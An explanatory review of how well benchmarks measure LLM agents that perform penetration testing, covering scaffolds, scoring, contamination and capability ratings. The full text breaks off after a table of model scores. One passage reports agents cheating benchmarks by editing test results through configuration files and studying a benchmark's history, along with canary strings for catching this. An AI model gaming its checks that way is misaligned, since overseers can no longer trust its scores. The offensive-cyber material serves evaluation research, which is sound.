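# How reliable are evaluations of AI agents that carry out cyber attacks?

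## What is tested, and what a score is meant to tell

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The work is slow and expensive when people do it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual price of one thorough assessment at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars, and the worldwide shortage of security staff at about 2.8 million. Since 2023 researchers have built penetration-testing agents to do some of this work. In such an agent, a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses the steps of the attack, and a control program carries them out. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted two papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

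Security firms test these agents to learn how well they find flaws for their owners' benefit, while governments and AI companies test them to learn how much harm the underlying model could do in the wrong hands. Both groups judge this by a score, usually the share of tasks the agent solved.

### The phases of a penetration test

He and colleagues divide a complete test into six phases:

- In reconnaissance, the tester gathers information about the target, such as which machines and services are reachable.
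- In scanning, the tester checks those services for weaknesses.
- Exploitation means using a weakness to make the system do something it should not allow, such as run the tester's own commands.
- Privilege escalation turns limited access to a machine into an administrator's control over it.
- Lateral movement is the step from one machine to others on the same network.
- In reporting, the tester writes down the findings so that the owner can repair the faults.

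Attackers don't follow this order strictly, because they need to do fresh reconnaissance after capturing each new machine. Other schemes divide the process differently. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, and the MITRE ATT&CK framework breaks the stages down into a long catalogue of specific techniques. Two studies that report results "by phase" may therefore define the phases differently.

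Testers also differ in how much they know at the start. In white-box testing they have the source code and design documents. In black-box testing they have only what the system exposes to the outside world, and grey-box testing lies in between. Peng and colleagues study agents only in black-box testing, which they treat as a different activity from checking source code for faults.

### The parts of an agent

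A language model only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that connects it to a computer. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a next step, for example a command that lists the services on a machine. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model reports success, gives up or runs out of budget.

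The tools are mostly the programs that human testers use, such as network scanners, along with a command line and a way to run newly written code. The budget is a limit on time, money, steps or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The record grows with every cycle until the model can no longer take it in at once, so the scaffold has to summarise it or drop parts of it. Some scaffolds also split the work among several copies of the model, with one planning and others carrying out the plan.

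These choices greatly affect the score. Peng and colleagues ran 13 published scaffolds on the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and one scored 42 while another scored 83. A statement that "model X solves 60% of the tasks" is therefore incomplete without the name of the scaffold.

### Three kinds of test

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a hacking puzzle with a secret string, the flag, hidden where only a successful attack can reach it. For example, a small website might keep the flag on a page for administrators, and the agent has to find a fault in the login check. Most of these puzzles come from competitions for people, so researchers can compare agents with humans. NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 competition tasks, lets researchers rank agents against 1,176 human teams. Cybench has 40 tasks and measures the difficulty of each by how long the first human team took to solve it. The longest of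 those times is 747 times the shortest. CTF tasks are cheap to run and easy to check, but each has a solution that somebody planted, and the target is usually an isolated system. He et al. conclude that tests in this style tend to overestimate what agents can do against real systems.

CVE exploitation tasks use real software with flaws listed as CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. For each task, the testers install a version of a program that still contains the flaw. They might install an outdated release of a web shop, for example, and ask the agent to read customer records that visitors have no permission to see. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks built on web applications, and CyberGym has 1,507 built on open-source software. Some of these tests start from a flaw that has already been found. ExploitBench measures whether a model can develop a working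 attack "given a vulnerability", in the words of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so it doesn't test the model's ability to find flaws.

Multi-machine scenarios come closest to a full penetration test, because the agent has to move from one computer to the next. They run in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a range called Zero Energy that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The agent starts on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ranges take a lot of work to make, and AISI's researchers spent five months on this one, according to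 Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

These kinds overlap. AutoPenBench, which He and colleagues group with the CVE tests, combines 11 real vulnerabilities with 22 artificial ones. Peng and colleagues use five classes, adding tests in which the agent attacks a single machine from start to finish and tests of one phase of an attack alone.

### What the testers must fix in advance

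One model can earn very different scores on different task sets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports success rates on the FrontierCyber task set of 63% for Easy tasks, 30% for Medium, 39% for Hard and zero for Elite. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels, rising slightly as the tasks supposedly became harder. Either the labels poorly reflect how difficult tasks are for a model, or the differences between levels are mostly noise.

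Hints also change the task. An agent that is given the source code, the name of the vulnerability or the address of the weak machine has less to do than one that is given only a company's name. According to OpenAI's figures for a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, reported in Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, the model completed 95% of the assigned tasks on one test of attacks against business software, but had 40.3% recall (the share of existing vulnerabilities it found) in black-box testing. These results are compatible because completing an assigned attack is a different task from finding every flaw in an unfamiliar system.

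Human help is easy to overlook. With PentestGPT, one of the earliest systems, a person typed the commands the model proposed and passed the results back. Even a careful operator may correct a typing error or skip a pointless step, and the score then partly reflects the operator's work.

A time or token limit can decide which of two models looks better. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, but their median times were 15.4 and 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped all runs after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have had a clear lead instead of a tie.

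The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on one set of scenarios and solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once". The second measure, which researchers call pass@k when the agent has k attempts, can rise but not fall as the number of attempts increases.

Finally, the testers need a way to check success without relying on the agent's own report. Of the 13 scaffolds that Peng and colleagues tested, eight produced a false flag on at least one challenge, for instance by mistaking a piece of encoded text for the real one. A program that compares the answer with the true flag catches the error, whereas a researcher who trusted the agent's closing message would record a success. But even a correct flag does not show that the agent could write the report a client pays for, and an agent that completes five steps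 out of six gets the same zero as one that never started. This binary scoring, with one point for full success and none for anything less, still dominates the field, according to findings by He and colleagues.

Testers should also state which version of the model they used. Commercial models come with safeguards that block many hacking requests, and testers often switch these off to measure what the model can do without them. The resulting score is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

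### Reliability, validity and comparability

A test is reliable if an agent gets the same result each time testers repeat it under the same conditions. If an agent solves six of ten tasks on Monday and three on Tuesday with nothing changed, neither score describes the agent well. Some variation is normal because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and it can be large when there are few tasks. An agent with an even chance of solving each of ten tasks will score below three or above seven in about one run out of nine. Testers can reduce this variation by using more tasks and averaging repeated runs, and they can report an error margin to show how much uncertainty remains. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published 95% confidence intervals with their ExploitBench results when they jointly assessed the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

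A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A test of the ability to discover unknown weaknesses might use ten old practice machines whose solutions hobbyists published years ago and the model read during training. If the agent solves nine of the ten every time, the test is perfectly reliable, but the score reflects the model's memory rather than its ability to discover weaknesses. Researchers call this problem contamination, and it is hard to rule out for any public task set.

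Scores are comparable if a reader can use them to judge which agent is better. Suppose one team gives its agent a single attempt at each of forty tasks and reports a score of 50%. Another team gives its agent five attempts at each of the same tasks, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports 60%. Both scores may be reliable and valid, but a reader cannot tell from them which agent is stronger, because the first agent might well have scored above 60% with five attempts per task.

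Writers in this field do not always distinguish these terms. He and colleagues name "evaluation reliability" as one of the field's three main open problems, but their main concern there is whether higher scores reflect real reasoning or adaptation to a particular test, which is a question of validity as the term is used here.

### Who relies on the scores

AI companies use test results to decide how much protection a new model needs. OpenAI does so under its Preparedness Framework, which ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, its models' scores on CTF challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025, and the company began to plan as though each new model could reach the capability level it calls High.

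The level above High is Critical, which a model reaches by meeting either of two conditions in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach Critical because, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model, it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it made Astra the first model to receive that rating.

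The evidence for the decision included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, but that score could not satisfy either condition, because the test supplies the vulnerability and OpenAI itself suspected contamination. OpenAI then built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. Security experts also directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This expert work bears much more directly on the threshold than the perfect score does. There is still no numerical cutoff at which a model becomes Critical. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, and OpenAI, which sells the model, makes that judgement.

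According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating led to stricter isolation during development, encryption of saved copies of the model and an alignment check that a model must pass before staff may use it. In November 2026 the company also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security research, as Critical, up from High for its predecessor, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

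Outside testing followed the Astra decision. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, a network with "no deliberately planted route to compromise". Anews reported that the institute's researchers saw the result as support for placing both models at Critical. The result fits the condition about complete attacks from a broad goal fairly well, since the agents received only an objective. The test could overstate the models' abilities, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the models easier access than AISI had intended. It could also understate them, because AISI pointed out that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's best performance elicitation,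 and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Government advice to organisations now rests partly on such tests. After the Zero Energy result, the UK National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it perhaps likely that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he also warned that the result was not proof that AI can reliably defeat well-protected organisations, or evidence that a model could escape the notice of a capable security team.

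## Reviews of the literature: published scores side by side

Most published scores come from researchers who tested their own agent on tasks they chose themselves. Literature reviews bring these scores together, and the broadest is the survey of 81 papers by He and colleagues. They searched a preprint server, Google Scholar and two academic libraries for work on language-model agents and penetration testing, and kept papers that made a concrete technical contribution. They then followed references to find papers they had missed. Two of them sorted the papers independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 81 papers, 36 present general-purpose agents, 19 present benchmarks and 11 present agents for a single kind of attack. The rest cover CTF agents, defence and earlier surveys.

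About 42% of the papers the survey covers are preprints, and it reports published scores without repeating the experiments. It is a good guide to what researchers have tried, but each number needs checking against the original paper.

### The 19 benchmarks

Eight of the benchmarks consist of CTF tasks, six of real or artificial vulnerabilities, and five of longer scenarios. He et al. count 11 whose main measure is binary success or pass@k. Four give partial credit, two rank agents against human teams, and two account for task difficulty.

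Pass@k scores are not directly comparable when k differs. CTFusion allows three attempts at each task, NYU CTF Bench and CVE-Bench allow five, and a study of live competitions allowed ten. If an agent has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its probability of solving the task at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 20% chance on every task would score about 20% with one attempt, 49% with three, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

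He and colleagues also averaged the best score on each benchmark by year. The average fell from 30% in 2023, a figure that comes from a single benchmark, to 25% in 2024 and below 15% in 2025–2026. It fell because researchers made harder tests, not because agents got worse. PACEbench, for example, puts firewalls that block suspicious requests in front of some of its web targets, and every agent tested scored zero on those tasks. These zeros reveal a weakness that all the agents share, but they can't show which agent is best.

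The survey's broadest claim is that three problems depend on one another: unreliable evaluation, weak performance on multi-stage attacks, and a shortage of good training data. Agents seldom complete long attacks, so there are few successful examples to train on. Researchers can train agents on writeups (published accounts of how people solved CTF tasks), but the test tasks often come from the same competitions. A higher score after training may then mean only that the agent has become familiar with the format. Unreliable tests can also hide how difficult long attacks are.

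These connections are plausible, but He and colleagues do not measure any of them. The survey's closing list of open challenges no longer has a separate entry for the shortage of data, and instead includes barriers to deployment and the lack of comparisons with commercial products. They also claim that researchers cannot address the three problems independently. This seems too strong, because AISI's Zero Energy range improved the testing of multi-stage attacks without anyone first solving the shortage of training data.

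### How researchers run their tests

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines test methods rather than scores. It reviews 19 papers available by May 2025, which describe 18 agents and the systems used to test them. Seven teams assembled a new test from existing CTF tasks, and ten made one from scratch. Only VulnBot, a system of several cooperating agents, was tested entirely on existing benchmarks, so nearly every agent in the review faced a different test.

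The tests were also small. The median number of tasks was 15, and on a test of that size one extra success raises the score by almost seven percentage points. Researchers typically ran each model five times, although some ran it only once. Only half of the papers stated how long a run could last, and the stated limits ranged from 15 to 60 steps or from 10 minutes to 48 hours. When a paper omits the limit, readers cannot tell whether an agent lacked the skill to finish a task or ran out of time.

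All 18 evaluations reported success as a binary result. Six also tracked intermediate steps, but without a common definition of a step. All but two used single machines as targets, and none included a defender who could respond to the attack.

Happe and Cito also found problems with the targets. Many researchers use practice machines made for teaching, which contain several weaknesses at once. In Happe's early experiments on such a machine, the models kept attacking the same easy weaknesses, so he and his colleagues switched to a separate machine for each type of weakness. The developers of another agent, PenHeal, listed the types of weakness on their practice machine to measure how many the agent found. Public guides to the machine describe types missing from that list, so Happe and Cito consider the measurement invalid.

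Comparisons with older software can mislead too. Some researchers compare their agents with ZAP, a program that scans websites for weaknesses. In one of its automatic modes, ZAP stops after a minute by default, which is too short to test a website properly. An agent that beats ZAP in this mode may do so because it had more time.

Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model and a limit of at least 32 steps per run. They took these numbers from the averages in the papers they reviewed, not from a calculation of how many runs a reliable result requires. With only five runs, an agent that has an even chance of solving a task will have a measured success rate of 20% or lower, or 80% or higher, three times out of eight.

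### When the success check is wrong

A program can catch false flags like those in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. Errors in the checking program itself are harder to catch, as are agents that reach the right answer by cheating. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) discuss both problems in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*. They divide the weaknesses of security benchmarks into benchmark vulnerabilities, temporal staleness and runtime uncertainty.

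Benchmark vulnerabilities are flaws in the test environment. An agent skilled enough to break into a target may also be able to break into the system that holds the answers or calculates the score. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents changed test results through configuration files and studied a benchmark's version history to work out how it was built. The auditors could exploit every task in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which test programming and command-line work, not hacking. They had encouraged some of the agents to cheat, so the audit shows that cheating is possible, but not how often agents cheat without encouragement.

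Temporal staleness means that a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful with age, because developers repair the flaws and the risk of contamination grows. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping some tasks so that researchers can compare results over time, and adding others from recent vulnerabilities and competitions.

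Runtime uncertainty covers whatever can vary while the agent works, including the model's random choices, the code it writes and the information it finds online. For example, an agent might write a program to search for flaws in some software, and that program might crash because of its own bug. A checking program that looks only for a crash would then record a vulnerability that the target never had.

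Better checks can prevent some of these errors. The web-testing agent AWE, for example, uses a real browser to confirm that an attack works. Checks can also be too strict. Happe and Cito warn that a checker looking for one particular command may miss the same step done with a newer tool. They recommend checking the step's result instead.

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend storing the answers where the agent cannot reach them and planting canaries, which are hidden random strings that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary appears in the agent's output, testers know the agent has accessed something it should not have. Testers could also tell an agent to cheat and see whether it succeeds on a budget of, say, $10,000. These precautions are sensible, but the article does not estimate how many published hacking scores are wrong, and its strongest evidence comes from benchmarks for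 other kinds of work.

### Scores by type of attack

The table below shows some of the scores that He and colleagues collected. Several of the agents specialise in one kind of attack. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. In SQL injection, the attacker hides database commands in ordinary input to a website, and in the "blind" form the site does not display the database's response. A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract attackers, and SSH is a common way to log in to a remote machine.

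| Attack and agent | Target | Success check | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux privilege escalation (PrivEx-LLM) | Simulated Linux systems | Higher privileges on the machine | 20 rounds | 95.8% |
| FreeBSD privilege escalation (Perses) | Simulated FreeBSD systems | Higher privileges on the machine | Not stated in the survey | 87.5% |
| Cross-site scripting (AWE) | Web applications from the XBOW benchmark | Confirmation in a real browser | Not stated in the survey | 87% |
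| Blind SQL injection (AWE) | Web applications from the XBOW benchmark | Confirmation in a real browser | Not stated in the survey | 66.7% |
| Attack over SSH (ARACNE) | Live honeypot | Not stated in the survey | Not stated in the survey | 60% |
| General penetration testing (AutoPenBench's own agent; Pentest-R1) | 33 artificial and real vulnerabilities | Completion of the whole task | 30 or 60 steps for AutoPenBench's own agent | 21%; 24.2% |

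Part of the difference between the scores may come from how much of the target the agent can see, so the scores don't show that agents are better at attacking Linux than websites. In the privilege escalation tests, the agent already has an account on the machine and can inspect its files and settings directly. A web-testing agent sees only what the site sends back. In blind SQL injection, that doesn't include the database's answer, so the agent must work it out from indirect signs.

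The goals also differ in how precisely testers can define them. In privilege escalation, an agent succeeds if it gains administrator rights. This task has attracted the most specialised agents, and He and colleagues think this is because the agent can observe the whole state of the target and success is exactly defined. The general tasks in AutoPenBench cover several kinds of attack, so an agent cannot rely on one familiar procedure.

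Scores vary widely even for one kind of attack. Another study of Linux privilege escalation in the survey reports 33% for a basic agent, 66% when the agent also reviewed its own mistakes, and 83% with full guidance. Human help also has a large effect. AutoPenBench reports 21% for its agent working alone and 64% for a version with human assistance.

The two scores in the last row, 21% and 24.2%, differ by only one task, since they correspond to seven and eight successes out of 33. They do not show the full range of results on AutoPenBench, because He and colleagues also list 72.72% for xOffense, a system whose developers had trained its model on 1,000 accounts of penetration tests.

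### How much a hint can change a score

*LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, an early experiment by Fang and colleagues (2024), gives the clearest example of the effect of hints. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some owners have not yet repaired. The researchers gave an agent using GPT-4 up to five attempts at each of 15 such flaws. According to He and colleagues, the agent succeeded on 87% (13 flaws) when it had the CVE description and on 7% (one flaw) when it did not.

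Without the description, the agent had to find the flaw before it could attack. The experiment is small, and GPT-4 is now a very old model, so neither percentage is much use for judging current agents. The comparison is still useful because the agent and the vulnerabilities stayed the same.

A newer and much larger benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, shows a similar pattern. Agents repaired 82.3% of the flaws when they only had to write the repair, but completed 7.6% of the tasks when they also had to find the flaw and demonstrate it. Because demonstrating the flaw is extra work too, the difference cannot all be due to the missing information.

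Some hints are less obvious. Cybench has an optional mode in which the agent answers a series of questions about the task, such as which files contain the login details. The questions let researchers measure partial progress, but they also guide the agent towards the solution, as Happe and Cito point out. A Cybench score from this mode is therefore not comparable with one from an agent given only the original task.

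Two tests can give agents the same kind of hint and still produce very different scores. CVE-Bench also allows five attempts and has a "one-day" setting, in which the agent receives information about a known vulnerability. Its developers' best result in that setting was 12.5%, or five of 40 tasks, far below the 87% in the experiment by Fang and colleagues. CVE-Bench sets eight possible goals for attacks on web applications, and the researchers traced 55–80% of the failures to agents that had not explored the target enough. One-day tasks can differ greatly in difficulty because the label describes only what the agent knows about the flaw.

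PenForge, a 2026 system that inspects a target and then creates specialised agents, scored three times as high on CVE-Bench as an earlier system, T-Agent, according to He and colleagues. They do not state the setting or the number of attempts behind this ratio, so it is unclear how PenForge's score compares with the original 12.5%.

In their survey, He and colleagues conclude from this group of benchmarks that current agents exploit fewer than 15% of real vulnerabilities even when they have the CVE description. The 87% result in the same part of the survey contradicts this. The claim also looks out of date given GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, even allowing for possible contamination.

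### The same agent on different benchmarks

Comparing one agent's scores on two benchmarks rules out differences between agents as a cause of the gap. He et al. make this comparison for PentestAgent, a system that searches the web for known attacks and adapts them to its target. They say that it scored 74.2% on its developers' benchmark and 21% on AutoPenBench, and they attribute the gap of 53.2 percentage points to the choice of benchmark.

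The 21% is not PentestAgent's score. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PentestAgent only on targets from VulHub and HackTheBox, two collections of vulnerable practice systems. Elsewhere in the survey, He and colleagues say that AutoPenBench's developers reported 21% for their own autonomous agent, which is almost certainly the source of the number.

The error matters because the survey relies on the gap between shared and purpose-built benchmarks to argue that scores depend heavily on the test. After the correction, no agent in its main comparison appears in both groups. The argument may still be right, but it needs better evidence.

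Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested PentestAgent and VulnBot in *PentestEval* on 12 realistic web scenarios, in which the agents had to complete an attack from start to finish. PentestAgent succeeded in 3% of attempts and VulnBot in 6%. PentestGPT reached 39% with human experts carrying out its suggestions and 31% when a program replaced them.

These percentages probably rest on few attempts. Yang and colleagues ran 180 end-to-end tests. If they divided these equally among the five language-model systems they compared, each system had 36 attempts, which is consistent with all four percentages. PentestAgent would then have succeeded once and VulnBot twice, too few successes to tell which is better. The gap between PentestAgent's 3% and its earlier 74.2% is far too large to be due to chance.

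The two PentestAgent scores, however, are based on different definitions of success. Shen and colleagues gave the agent a network address and counted a success if it exploited the vulnerable software without help. Most of their 67 targets each reproduced a single CVE, and they rated 50 of the targets easy. Yang and colleagues made scenarios that usually require several actions in sequence and often end with control of the server. Shen and colleagues said that combining several vulnerabilities was beyond the scope of their work. Their own tests also found a lower success rate on practice machines from HackTheBox, where PentestAgent gained access to six out of 11.

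Longer attacks probably do not explain all of the fall to 3%. In three of the 12 PentestEval scenarios, the experts' solution has only two actions: using one flaw to run commands on the server, and then establishing control over it. If PentestAgent had solved these three scenarios 74.2% of the time and failed all the others, it would have scored about 19%.

Other differences between the tests may have contributed. Each PentestEval scenario contains between five and 94 weaknesses, so an agent has to choose which to pursue, whereas a typical VulHub target is built around one. The starting information also differed, but this should have helped PentestAgent in the later test, because Yang and colleagues gave every system a prepared profile of the target, while Shen and colleagues made PentestAgent do its own reconnaissance. The language model is a less likely cause, because Yang and colleagues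 used GPT-4o for all the systems, and Shen and colleagues, who write "GPT-4" in their results, list GPT-4o among the models they tested.

VulnBot's scores are even harder to compare. According to Happe and Cito, its developers tested it on AutoPenBench and on another group's set of practice machines, using three models and limits of 15 or 24 steps. Yang and colleagues tested it with only one model on PentestEval, which has different targets and requires a complete attack. VulnBot scored 6% there, and the difference between that and a score in the earlier tests would combine the effects of all these changes.

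The same difficulty remains when two agents are tested on the same benchmark. EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, both made for CTF tasks, scored 13.5% and 19.0% on NYU CTF Bench. He et al. attribute D-CIPHER's lead to its division of the work among three agents. But the systems also differ in their prompts, their tools and how they handle long outputs, and it is impossible to tell from the two scores which of these differences mattered. D-CIPHER's developers obtained more direct evidence by removing the agent that plans the work, which lowered the system's score from 19.0% to 14.0%.

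## Controlled comparisons: different agents, same model and same tasks

Developers usually test a new agent with a recent language model and then compare its score with those of older agents that used older models. If the new agent scores higher, this comparison can't show how much of its lead comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) calls this the attribution problem. It matters to a company deciding whether a scaffold is worth paying for, and to a government judging a model's danger, which needs to know how far a better scaffold could raise the model's score.

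Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, tested several systems on 120 vulnerable applications from VulHub, but not all with the same model. They ran PentestGPT and PentestAgent with OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest model each one supports, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming assistant, with the newer Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code got much further into the attacks than the other systems, but we can't tell from this comparison alone whether that was because of the assistant or its model.

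Researchers can avoid the problem by giving every scaffold the same model and the same tasks. Two studies from 2026 do this with tasks from XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing. The set has 104 small web applications, each with a hidden flag, and covers 26 types of weakness. XBOW paid penetration-testing firms to write original tasks and kept them private until it released the set in 2024. The files contain a marker string so that AI developers can leave the tasks out of their training data, but this only works if the developers do so.

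### Thirteen scaffolds with one model

Peng and colleagues chose 22 of the XBOW tasks: nine Easy, nine Medium and four Hard. They left out pure puzzles that had little to do with real faults. They tested 13 open-source scaffolds and two baselines, Claude Code and a similar assistant called Kimi CLI. The baselines had only a short prompt and a set of tools. All 15 systems used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, even Claude Code, which normally runs with Anthropic's models.

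Each system attempted every task twice. A success earned two points on an Easy task, three on a Medium task and five on a Hard task, so the maximum was 36 + 54 + 40 = 130 points.

| System | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
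| Kimi CLI (baseline) | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Claude Code (baseline) | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT (automated version) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

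The totals are points, not percentages, and harder tasks are worth more, which affects the ranking. LuaN1aoAgent and XBow-Competition (a scaffold, despite its name) each succeeded in 30 of 44 attempts, but LuaN1aoAgent scored six more points because more of its successes were on harder tasks. The scaffolds' budgets also differed, because the researchers mostly kept each one's own step limit.

The main comparison produced 660 logs, and further experiments brought the total to more than 1,500. Over 15 people with security training spent four months reading them all. This review is the study's main strength, because the logs often show why an attempt failed.

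### What specialised parts add

The two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, beat nine of the 13 specialised scaffolds. Two of the specialised scaffolds run on top of these agents and added almost nothing to their scores. XBow-Competition, which uses Kimi CLI, scored 77 against 72 for Kimi CLI alone, a difference of one success on a Hard task. Tinyctfer, which uses Claude Code, scored 68 against 69 for Claude Code alone.

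One possible reason, judging from the logs, is that Tinyctfer makes the model write and run a Python script for every test, while the baseline can send a request from the command line and read the reply at once. On one task, Tinyctfer recorded only that the website had blocked an attempt, but the baseline kept the full error message, which gave the reason for the refusal.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that single-agent scaffolds do better than most multi-agent ones, because three of the top six specialised systems use one agent. Two of the three, XBow-Competition and Tinyctfer, benefit from the commercial assistants they are built on. The third, CyberStrikeAI, finished one point ahead of newmapta, which uses several agents. The winner, CTFSOLVER, runs several agents that try different attacks in parallel. The number of agents may therefore matter less than the quality of the software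 that runs them.

Several of the scaffolds have a knowledge base of attack techniques and security advice that the agent can consult. When the researchers removed it from six of them, four scores rose: Cruiser's from 42 to 57, LuaN1aoAgent's from 83 to 90, CyberStrikeAI's from 55 to 61 and H-Pentest's from 48 to 49. XBow-Competition's score fell from 77 to 71 and CTFSOLVER's from 88 to 84.

Most of these changes are too small to show whether a knowledge base helps or harms. LuaN1aoAgent's seven-point change comes from one more Easy success and one more Hard success. When the researchers increased CyberStrikeAI's tools from 30 to 115, they attributed the three-point gain to chance.

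Cruiser's improvement of seven successes is more convincing. According to the logs, sample passwords in its knowledge base led it to keep trying the wrong logins. But Cruiser consulted the knowledge base in only nine of its 44 attempts, so the knowledge base could explain the whole improvement only if it caused seven of those nine to fail. Chance probably played a part here too.

A knowledge base clearly helped on one Easy task, which uses a known flaw in the Apache web server. CTFSOLVER's library contains a ready-made test for that flaw. The scaffold solved the task in both attempts with the library and in neither attempt without it, which accounts for all four points it lost when the library was removed. The other 14 systems succeeded in six of 28 attempts. When they failed, they had usually identified the flaw but could not build a working attack. A library like this is useful in practice,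 but it makes the score depend on whether the developers happened to include the right entry.

Peng and colleagues consider memory management the main difference between strong and weak scaffolds. CHYing, for example, keeps only the last ten messages, so it loses early discoveries and repeats old attempts. The explanation is plausible, but they based it on reading logs and did not test any scaffold with only its memory changed.

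### False flags and an attack in two parts

An agent stops working once it identifies a string as the flag, so a false flag can make a promising attempt fail. On one Medium task, several agents decoded a string on the website's home page, got a joke phrase in curly brackets and treated it as the flag.

Sometimes the scaffold causes the error. While working on a Hard task, the model in sub-agent-autopt wrote a placeholder flag in its notes. The scaffold's pattern-matching code treated the placeholder as a real flag and ended the attempt, although the model had not claimed success. Developers can fix this in the code. It is harder to stop models from misreading strings, and stronger models also do this. CTFSOLVER mistook the joke phrase for a flag when it ran with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

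Peng and colleagues say the problem affected eight of 13 scaffolds, but their detailed count lists only six, so its extent is uncertain. CHYing has the most cases in that count, with false flags on nine of the 22 tasks.

One false flag came from a task in which the agent must place a file on the server through one weakness and use another to make the server process it. SickHackShark completed both steps, but then mistook its own test text for the flag.

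Five of the 30 attempts at this task succeeded (16.67%). In ten attempts the agent did not find all the weaknesses, in 11 it found them but did not combine them, and in four it tried to combine them and failed. The low success rate reflects the limits of DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 more than those of agents in general. XBow-Competition, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI failed every attempt with that model, but all three solved the task consistently with Opus 4.6.

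Peng and colleagues credit the successes of LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark to how these scaffolds store their discoveries. On this task, each scaffold succeeded in one of two attempts, but so did each of the two baselines, which have no special store for discoveries. These results therefore do little to support the explanation.

### Splitting a gap between two scores

The researchers also ran two of the scaffolds with five different models:

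| Model | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 77 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 68 | 91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 |

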